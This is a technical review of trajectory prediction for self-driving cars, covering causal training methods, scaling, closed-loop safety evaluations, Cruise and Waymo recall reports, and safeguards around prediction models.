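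| Model | minADE without bottleneck (m) | With bottleneck (m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 ± 0.010 | 1.042 ± 0.016 | −1% |
| MTR | 0.673 ± 0.003 | 0.664 ± 0.003 | −1% |
| EDA | 0.654 ± 0.004 | 0.640 ± 0.006 | −2% |
| BeTop | 0.988 ± 0.002 | 1.018 ± 0.023 | +3% |
| LAformer | 0.948 ± 0.012 | 0.985 ± 0.006 | +4% |

The gains are small, and QEANet's is within the variation between runs. QEANet improved by about as much when it received no neighbours, so better use of neighbours cannot explain its gain. Jost and colleagues suggest that LAformer did not benefit because it already filters the lanes and uses neighbours less.

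The bottleneck reduced LAformer's sensitivity to random noise added to the observed tracks by about two-thirds, but QEANet's by only 4% to 10%. LAformer was also less accurate with the bottleneck.

In the deletion test, the bottleneck lowered MTR's sensitivity to non-causal agents by 9% and to causal agents by 6%. For EDA, the reductions were 13% and 10%. The models mostly became less sensitive to both kinds of agents, and which agents were helpful still varied between training runs. Jost and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck does not help models distinguish causal from non-causal agents.

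### Causal supervision from simulation

Rahimi and colleagues also used the effects they had measured in simulation, by removing one person at a time, as training labels. For each neighbour *i*, the encoder processes the scene with and without that neighbour, and a small network turns the results into vectors *p_i* and *p*. The distance between them is

*d_i* = 1 − sim(*p*, *p_i*)

where sim is the cosine similarity. Removing an influential neighbour should produce a large distance, and removing an irrelevant one should produce a small distance. The researchers tried two ways of training the encoder to do this.

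The contrastive loss uses only the labels "causal" and "non-causal". With *d*⁺ as the distance for a causal neighbour and *k* running over the non-causal ones, it is

*L* = −log [exp(*d*⁺/τ) / (exp(*d*⁺/τ) + Σ_k exp(*d_k*/τ))]

This pushes all causal neighbours far away, whether they made the target swerve or barely slow down. The ranking loss also uses the size of the effect. If neighbour *i* has a smaller effect than neighbour *j*,

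*L* = max(0, *d_i* − *d_j* + *m*)

where *m* is a small margin, 0.001 in their experiments. If the distances are 0.30 for the weaker neighbour and 0.20 for the stronger, the loss is 0.101. If they are the other way round, it is zero.

#### Denser crowds

The training scenes had an average of 13 people in an open area. One test set had 30 people per scene, with more of them close to the target and more irrelevant people behind it. Another had 21 people in a narrow street. AutoBot trained with the ranking loss generally had a lower error than ordinary AutoBot, the contrastive version and a version trained with non-causal agents deleted. Rahimi and colleagues show these results only in charts, averaged over five runs.

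This is the most direct test of a density shift among the methods in this section, because the simulated people follow the same rules at every density. That also makes it easier than real traffic, and the simulation has no parked cars, road types or districts that could make crowding a spurious cue. The test shows that modelling who affects whom more accurately helps prediction in a denser crowd, but it doesn't show that the ranking loss removes a shortcut based on the number of agents.

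#### Real recordings

Real recordings have no such labels, so Rahimi and colleagues trained AutoBot on two tasks at once, forecasting real paths and ranking simulated neighbours:

*L* = *L*_forecast (real scenes) + α *L*_causal (simulated scenes)

The table shows the average displacement error in metres over the five ETH-UCY sites, for different shares of the real training data.

| Training | 25% of real data | 50% | 100% |
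|---|---|---|---|
| Real scenes only | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Simulated scenes added, no causal labels | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.509 |
| Ranking loss | 0.516 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

Training with the ranking loss on simulated scenes and a quarter of the real data gave about the same accuracy as training on all the real data without simulation. With all the real data, adding simulated scenes and the ranking loss reduced the error by 2.3 cm, or 4%, but adding simulated scenes without causal labels reduced it by 1 cm. The contrastive loss did no better than those unlabelled scenes when all the real data was used, so the sizes of the causal effects seem to matter.

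The gain is still surprising, because the simulator models these pedestrians poorly. When used directly as a forecaster, it had an average error of 1.28 m. The ranking of neighbours by how much they matter apparently transfers better than the simulated paths do.

The ranking loss also lowered the error by 3% on the basketball recordings, and by 10% for a different model on JRDB, a dataset recorded by a robot moving among people. When that model could make five forecasts, the reduction was 3%. None of these tests involved vehicles. Adapting the method to driving would require a simulator in which lanes, signals and rights of way also determine who affects whom, and any mistakes in those rules would produce wrong labels.

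### The challenge from well-tuned ordinary training

Many training methods designed for unfamiliar settings look better than ordinary training because their developers spent more effort on them than on the baseline. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods with ordinary training on several image datasets. With equally careful tuning, ordinary training did about as well on average as the best alternatives.

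No comparable study seems to exist for trajectory prediction, but the evidence above suggests the same conclusion. Forecast-MAE's error differed by 18% between two tables in one paper, and MTR's sensitivity differed by half between two research groups. These differences in baseline results are larger than most of the reported gains.

One reply is that an average over ordinary benchmarks is the wrong test. If no strong correlation reverses between the training and test images, a method that protects against reversals has nothing to fix. The noise experiment shows how much such methods can help when a correlation does reverse, but not whether reversals that large occur in real cities.

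Ahmadi and colleagues also argue that a model should lose a little accuracy on the familiar benchmark when it stops using spurious features, because an ordinary model gains slightly from them there. This reasoning is sound, but a model can also lose accuracy because it has discarded something useful, and only a lower error in a new place can rule that out. In their own test in new places, one measure improved by 3 cm and the other did not improve.

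### More data and larger models

The main alternative to these methods is to train larger models on more driving data. Liu and colleagues and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues both argue that this would not solve the problem, because statistical learning picks up correlations at any scale, but neither paper tests the claim on driving. Liu and colleagues cite work on images by Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who found that enlarging a model could raise its error on the rare examples where a spurious correlation does not hold, even as its average error fell.

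The case for scale has become stronger since then. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving, nearly 900 times the amount in the public Waymo dataset. They found that performance improved as a power law of training compute, and that closed-loop results improved too. No causal method has shown gains over a comparable range.

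More data helps with accidental patterns, as the deletion test showed for MultiPath++. It also helped CaDeT, a model designed to resist spurious features, whose sensitivity in the same test fell from 14% to 10% when its training data doubled.

When a correlation holds throughout the data, collecting more of the same data does not remove it. In the two-site example, more scenes from A and B would not stop a model from relying on the crowding cue, but scenes from a site C where the cue fails could. If the crowding cue is right only 10% of the time at C, then C must supply more than 13% of all scenes before the junction cue becomes the better single cue in the pooled data, and 47% before crowding stops being informative altogether. Fleets that record mostly where they already operate are unlikely to reach such shares by chance.

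A large model can instead learn to recognise places like C and use crowding only elsewhere. This lowers the error at all three sites, which is a real improvement for a company that drives only in places like those. However, the shortcut remains, and the model's performance in a fourth kind of place depends on which of the known ones it resembles.

Scale can therefore remove some shortcuts and hide others. Suppose scenes like those at C make up 1% of both the training and test data. The crowding rule is then wrong in about 16% of test scenes and the junction rule in 25%, so the crowding rule scores better on the benchmark even though it fails in 90% of the scenes at C. To find out whether a larger model has lost the shortcut, developers would have to score those scenes separately at each scale. The deletion test and held-out cities are practical ways to do this because developers do not need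 to know in advance which cue is at fault.

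## From a wrong forecast to an unsafe manoeuvre

A forecast error becomes dangerous when it changes what the vehicle does and the vehicle cannot correct itself in time. In a hypothetical example, an autonomous vehicle is about to turn left across an oncoming lane and needs 3.5 s from the start of the turn to clear that lane completely. An oncoming car is 40 m from the point where the paths cross. The model forecasts that the car will drive at 10 m/s and arrive after 4.0 s, half a second after the vehicle has cleared the lane, so the planner starts the turn. The car actually drives at 15 m/s and arrives after 2.7 s. If the vehicle enters the oncoming lane 2 s into the turn, it will still be there when the car arrives.

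Either of the two failures could produce such a forecast. A model that associates crowds with stopping might predict that the car will slow down because many people are standing on the pavement. A model trained where drivers slow down to let others turn might predict the same behaviour in a city where drivers don't do this.

The vehicle updates its forecasts several times a second, so it may be able to correct a wrong one in time. Suppose it approaches the oncoming lane at 5 m/s, needs 0.3 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 0.3 × 5 + 5²/(2 × 5) = 4 m to stop, so it has to react within the first 1.2 s of the turn. An error that disappears after half a second therefore does no harm. An error caused by the crowd may last longer, because the crowd is still there when the model makes its next forecast.

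The opposite error makes a vehicle stop for a conflict that would never have happened.

| Forecast speed | True speed | Forecast arrival | True arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 4.0 s | 2.7 s | The vehicle turns into the car's path |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 4.0 s | 8.0 s | The vehicle turns safely |
| 15 m/s | 10 m/s | 2.7 s | 4.0 s | The vehicle waits, or brakes if it is already turning |

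Waiting usually only causes a delay, but hard braking can cause a crash. If another car is following 10 m behind at 10 m/s and its driver takes 1.5 s to react, the car travels 15 m before it starts to brake. It will hit the autonomous vehicle even if it then brakes just as hard. A vehicle that brakes in the middle of a junction may also stop in front of oncoming traffic.

### Why distance error says little about safety

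The forecasts in all three rows are wrong by 5 m after one second, 10 m after two and 15 m after three. They therefore have the same average displacement error, 10 m, although only the first puts the vehicle in the car's path. The measure does not depend on the direction of an error. It also gives a parked car as much weight as the car the vehicle is about to cross in front of, and the best-of-six versions do not take into account which forecast the planner would have acted on.

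Closed-loop tests measure how well the vehicle drives. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight prediction methods to two planners in a simulator where other road users react to the vehicle. The methods ranged from assuming constant speed to neural networks. They scored the driving on safety, comfort and efficiency, and compared the scores with each method's error on recorded scenes from the same simulator. They found no significant correlation for either planner. With DESPOT, the more sophisticated planner, methods with larger errors tended to result in better driving.

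The errors matched driving performance better when Tran and colleagues measured them during the simulated drives. A different forecast changes how the vehicle acts, and so how other road users respond, which no recording can show. Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0% of the mismatch to this effect for the simpler planner and 70.3% for DESPOT. For the simpler planner, they also attribute 70% to scoring several forecasts instead of one, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. The DESPOT result is also weak, because the paper's figures imply a correlation of about −0.5 between error and driving performance, which could easily arise by chance with eight methods.

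The forecasting method's running time also mattered. When DESPOT had to plan in real time, the constant-speed method scored 0.753 and HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 times as long to run, scored 0.616. With thirty times as long to plan, the constant-speed method scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753. A more accurate forecast can therefore make driving worse if it takes so long to compute that the planner has too little time left to use it.

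Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Measuring What Matters*, testing three models trained on Waymo data on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. Forecast accuracy correlated negatively with overall driving performance (−0.34 to −0.40), so the vehicle tended to drive worse in scenes where the forecasts were better. Speed may explain part of this, because distance errors are small in slow traffic, where the vehicle also makes little progress. Accuracy had close to no correlation with the collision measure (0.02 to 0.12).

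Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards a wide spread of forecasts in critical scenes and accuracy in simple ones. Higher scores were at least associated with better overall performance for all three models, but the correlations, 0.18 to 0.27, were too weak for a developer to rely on the score to choose the safer model.

#### The planner can matter more than the model

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) tested prediction models with two planners in 50 scenes from nuPlan, a driving dataset with its own simulator. The scenes were chosen because the vehicle and another road user were on course to reach the same place at nearly the same time. One planner used only the most likely forecast for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared separate plans for different forecasts but started them all identically, so that it could delay choosing between them until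 it was clear which forecast was right.

| Prediction model | minADE during the drives (m) | Collisions, single-forecast planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 12% | 2% |
| MTR | 0.94 | 12% | 8% |
| MTR, 86% fewer parameters | 0.98 | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer, 74% fewer parameters | 0.88 | 10% | 4% |
| AutoBot | 1.07 | 14% | 8% |
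| AutoBot, 50% fewer parameters | 1.18 | 14% | 4% |
| Simple physics | 1.52–2.93 | 18% | 4% |

Changing the planner reduced collisions with every model. With the single-forecast planner, the vehicle collided in six of the 50 scenes even when the forecasts were perfect. Some of those collisions may have been artificial, because other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not brake for the vehicle.

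The differences between models are much less certain, since one collision changes a rate by two percentage points. With the contingency planner, the smaller version of MTR had fewer collisions than the full version (one compared with four), but with the other planner it had more (eight compared with six). Very inaccurate predictions did make driving worse. With the contingency planner, predictions from simple physics led to the lowest overall driving score, 0.748, while those from the neural networks led to scores between 0.790 and 0.850.

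The errors were also larger in interactive scenes, where they mattered most. MTR's minADE was 0.64 m on nuPlan's ordinary test scenes and 0.94 m during the drives through the 50 interactive scenes.

#### Evidence that accuracy does help

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo reached a more favourable conclusion in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained one type of model at many sizes, adapted each version to plan the vehicle's own path and ran it through 30-second simulated scenes. Open-loop errors and failures in simulation both fell steadily as training computation increased. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found no link between the two because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective all at once.

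This is a good explanation for part of the disagreement. A large improvement within one family of models probably does lead to better driving, but a difference of a few centimetres between two unrelated models is weak evidence that one drives better. However, the Waymo study also counted a scene as a failure if the vehicle made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Its closed-loop measure therefore partly rewards imitation, as distance error does, and the paper does not report collisions separately.

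A planned path that is closer to a human driver's is not necessarily safer. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a planner's paths were closer to the human driver's in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in those it completed (2.0 m). *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests in which the camera-based planners UniAD and VAD met a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle and collided in 89% and 93% of runs, respectively. These situations were deliberately dangerous, so the rates do not describe ordinary driving.

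### Irrelevant vehicles and the vehicle's own driving

None of these studies shows whether a shortcut caused the bad driving. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer by repeating the deletion test in a closed loop. They trained driving policies on Waymo scenes, some by imitation and some by trial and error in simulation, then randomly removed other vehicles from 10,000 validation scenes.

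When Jeon and colleagues removed every other vehicle from the road, both kinds of policy left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. They conclude that the policies relied partly on other vehicles in a spurious way, perhaps using them to judge where the road ran. As with Roelofs and colleagues' test, the emptied scenes may instead have been unfamiliar, and the paper suggests that the shortage of such scenes in the Waymo data contributed. Policies trained on more data showed a smaller decline. Under either explanation the vehicle drove worse, which no test on replayed recordings could have shown.

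The researchers also analysed the policies' networks before collisions using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a neighbouring vehicle's future position from a network's internal numbers. For the imitation policy, the signal for nearby vehicles became strong only in the last second before impact. That is too late to stop a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, which needs 1.7 s when braking at 6 m/s². The trial-and-error policy showed a similar pattern, but it had few collisions to analyse.

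Finally, Jeon and colleagues edited the models' internal numbers to change the forecast for one neighbour. The policy's own intended path, as read by another probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy and 37 of 58 for the other policy. SMART, an established prediction model, changed its path in 40 of 64. This is direct evidence that forecasts influence plans inside such networks. In some cases the edit corrected a wrong forecast, and the new path was often safer, but there were only 34 such corrections across the three models, and nobody drove the corrected paths.

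### Testing on riskier scenes

Ordinary test scenes contain few situations where an error could lead to a crash. In *SafeShift*, Stoler and colleagues applied their hidden-danger score to about 170,000 Waymo scenes. For the what-if case, they assumed a road user stays in lane at a constant speed, as a distracted driver might. They held out the 20% of scenes with the highest risk scores and trained two models on the rest.

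| | Average error, ordinary → risky scenes (m) | Collision rate, ordinary → risky scenes |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.044 → 0.100 |
| A-VRNN | 1.99 → 2.13 | 0.042 → 0.099 |
| Recorded paths | – | 0.005 → 0.017 |

The collision rate is the average number of other road users whose recorded paths a forecast runs into. MTR's collision rate more than doubled, while its average distance error rose by only 2 cm. A developer who looked only at distance error would have concluded that the model did equally well on both sets.

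Part of the increase comes from the scenes themselves. Even the recorded paths overlapped more than three times as often in the risky set, probably because people pass closer to each other there and the recorded positions are not exact. But the overlap rate for recorded paths rose by only 0.012, compared with 0.056 for MTR. A predicted collision is not an actual crash, but it may lead a planner to brake unnecessarily or to expect a gap that will not exist.

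Holding out unusual road shapes instead had the opposite effect, lowering MTR's collision rate from 0.060 to 0.051. A test in unfamiliar surroundings therefore does not necessarily test safety. On Navarro and colleagues' more recent safety split, predicted collisions again rose much more than distance errors.

Stoler and colleagues also tried to reduce the collisions. They gave risky road users more weight in training, added the risk score to the model's input, and rewarded the model for assigning a high probability to the forecast with the fewest collisions. In the risky scenes, MTR's collision rate fell by 14%, to 0.086, and A-VRNN's fell by 6%. The paper describes MTR's loss of accuracy as slight, but its average error in those scenes rose by 20%, from 0.74 m to 0.89 m. Used alone, the reward for avoiding collisions produced about half of MTR's improvement, and the risk scores produced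 none.

### Recalls that involved a wrong forecast

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. For a self-driving fleet, the recall is usually a software update that the company has already installed. Three of these reports describe a wrong forecast of another road user's movement.

#### A speeding car in a right-turn lane

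*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), from the robotaxi company Cruise, describes a crash on 3 June 2022 that resembles the left-turn example. A driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software forecast that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard. The other car then left its lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

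The software predicted a conflict that did not happen, and braking for it left the Cruise car in the junction. Cruise argues that the software chose the lesser of two risks, and notes that the police found the speeding driver most at fault. It also told the regulator that the update improved prediction in similar conditions, and that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

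The software may have learned a shortcut here. A model that links right-turn lanes with right turns will usually be correct, but it may give too little weight to a driver's speed, much as the straight-lane bias in nuScenes hides a sideways movement. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, the highest safe speed in a bend of 12 m radius is about 9 m/s. This driver was doing 18 m/s and would have had to halve that speed before turning, which takes about 20 m of braking at 6 m/s². Still, expecting a right turn was not unreasonable, because drivers in a turn lane are required to turn and most do. The filing does not describe how the software weighed lane and speed, and the field for the cause of the defect contains only "NR", for not reported.

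#### An articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus that had just pulled out in front of it. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software had first detected both halves of the articulated bus, but the rear half hid the front half as the bus moved into the lane. The bus then slowed down, but the software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car began braking too late.

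Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and installed a correction on all 300 affected vehicles within two days of the crash. The fault can be explained without a learned shortcut. The software had a specific error in how it handled a hidden vehicle section, and it gave more weight to the resulting inference than to the visible slowing of the rear half. The filing does not specify whether the faulty part was a trained network or hand-written code, so a shortcut is not strictly ruled out, but the filing contains no evidence of one.

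#### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the shared centre turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane beside it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that was not directly behind the vehicle towing it. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

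Vehicles nearly always move the way they face, and towed vehicles nearly always follow the one in front. A model that had learned either rule would forecast this pickup's path wrongly. Such a shortcut could explain the error, but so could the rarity of similar situations in the training data, and Waymo does not say what the software forecast or why. The second crash shows that the error was systematic. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so they all share its faults.

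| Recall | What the software got wrong | What the vehicle did | Learned shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2022 | Expected a car in a turn lane to turn | Braked hard in the junction | Possible, not shown |
| Cruise, 2023 | Expected a slowing bus to keep moving | Braked too late | Filing gives another explanation |
| Waymo, 2024 | Misjudged a pickup towed at an angle | Drove into it | Possible, not shown |

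None of the filings mentions traffic density or a move to a new city. They also don't show how often forecasts are wrong, because they omit wrong forecasts that caused no crash. Cruise's 2022 filing reports one crash caused by a wrong forecast in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. Because there was only one such crash, the 95% confidence interval for the true crash rate is wide, from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million.

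### Recalls with other causes

Several better-known recalls had little to do with forecasting. In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then tried to pull over. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* lists the collision detection subsystem as the component, so the recall concerned how the software recognised a crash that had already happened.

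Several Waymo recalls cover faults that a perfect forecast of every other road user would not have corrected, because the vehicle had to recognise a condition of the road and respond correctly to it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off before the bus had switched off its red lights or withdrawn its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Other Waymo recalls in 2026 concern construction zones, closed freeway lanes and junctions directed by officers. Some of these faults may still appear more often in unfamiliar places, where signs and roadworks look different, but they are not evidence of shortcuts in trajectory prediction.

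### Crash rates and new cities

The strongest evidence in the industry's favour comes from injury statistics. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo used data up to January 2025 to compare the company's driverless cars with human drivers on similar roads in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The Waymo cars had a 96% lower rate of collisions with other vehicles at intersections that led to a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

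Wrong forecasts should do the most damage at intersections, so the result limits how often they can be causing injuries in those cities. Waymo employees did the analysis, but they took the crashes from reports that companies must file with the regulator, which makes the count easier to check. Because the figures describe the whole system, including the planner and every safeguard, the prediction model could still rely on shortcuts that the rest of the software usually makes harmless.

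The company had already tested its cars in all four cities, and traffic in all of them keeps right. Waymo later announced plans for Tokyo (in December 2024) and London (in October 2025), where traffic keeps left. A low crash rate in Phoenix is encouraging for Tokyo to the extent that it results from good sensors and cautious planning, which are also useful in other cities. It is weak evidence that forecasts that depend on how people drive in Phoenix would be accurate in Tokyo.

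### Safeguards around the prediction model

The simplest protection is a larger margin. In the left-turn example, a planner that uses the forecast of 10 m/s needs the oncoming car to be at least 35 m away, because the turn takes 3.5 s. A planner that allows for 15 m/s needs 52.5 m and would have waited. But where most gaps are about 45 m long, a vehicle with the larger margin would rarely be able to turn, and the drivers behind it might take risks.

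A contingency planner has smaller drawbacks. It could start the turn in the same way under both forecasts and decide within the first 1.2 s whether to continue or stop before the oncoming lane. In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests with MTR, the contingency planner lowered the average speed from 8.9 to 8.4 m/s and made the ride less smooth. It can also prepare only for futures that the model has forecast. If the model has learned a shortcut that links a crowd on the pavement to slowing, and all six forecasts therefore show the car slowing, the planner will not prepare for the car to keep its speed.

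Other safeguards check the plan after the planner has made it. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds such a safeguard to VAD. On 220 simulated routes, it reduced collisions from 117 to 97. Collisions per kilometre fell proportionally more, from 8.19 to 5.62, because the vehicle also drove further. In a test on 36 routes, removing the safeguard's geometric feasibility check raised collisions from 10 to 17. The remaining collision rate is far too high for a public road, so the result shows that a check can improve a weak planner, but not how safe a commercial system is.

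A fallback gives little protection if it depends on the forecast it is supposed to guard against. Cruise's reflexive planner, a safety feature, braked in June 2022 because of a wrong forecast. A more independent rule would be based only on what is physically possible, for example whether the approaching car could still slow down enough to turn.

Developers can also train a model on the consequences of its own forecasts. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trained a model to predict its own vehicle's path in a simulation where other road users react. Compared with training on recordings, this reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and up to 79.5% in denser scenes from another dataset.

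When a fault appears, a company can restrict where and how its cars drive. After the 2022 crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making left turns across oncoming traffic and reduced the area they served. It gradually reintroduced the turns after updating the software. A vehicle that detects an unfamiliar situation could apply similar limits by itself, if its uncertainty estimates were reliable enough.

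The most direct way to check forecasts against local conventions is to test in the new city before carrying passengers. For Tokyo, Waymo planned to begin with cars driven manually by staff of a local taxi company, Nihon Kotsu. While a person drives, the software can make forecasts without acting on them, and engineers can compare each one with what happened next. The most useful measure would be the number of errors that would have changed the vehicle's plan, rather than the average distance in metres between forecast and actual positions. One such error is misjudging a gap when turning right, which in Tokyo means crossing oncoming traffic.

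Such a test takes longer to find rare errors than common ones. If software makes no dangerous error in 10,000 turns, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 123,560, the figure in Cruise's 2022 filing, would take about 370,000 turns without a dangerous error. A fleet of 80 cars, each making 20 such turns a day, would need almost eight months to complete them.
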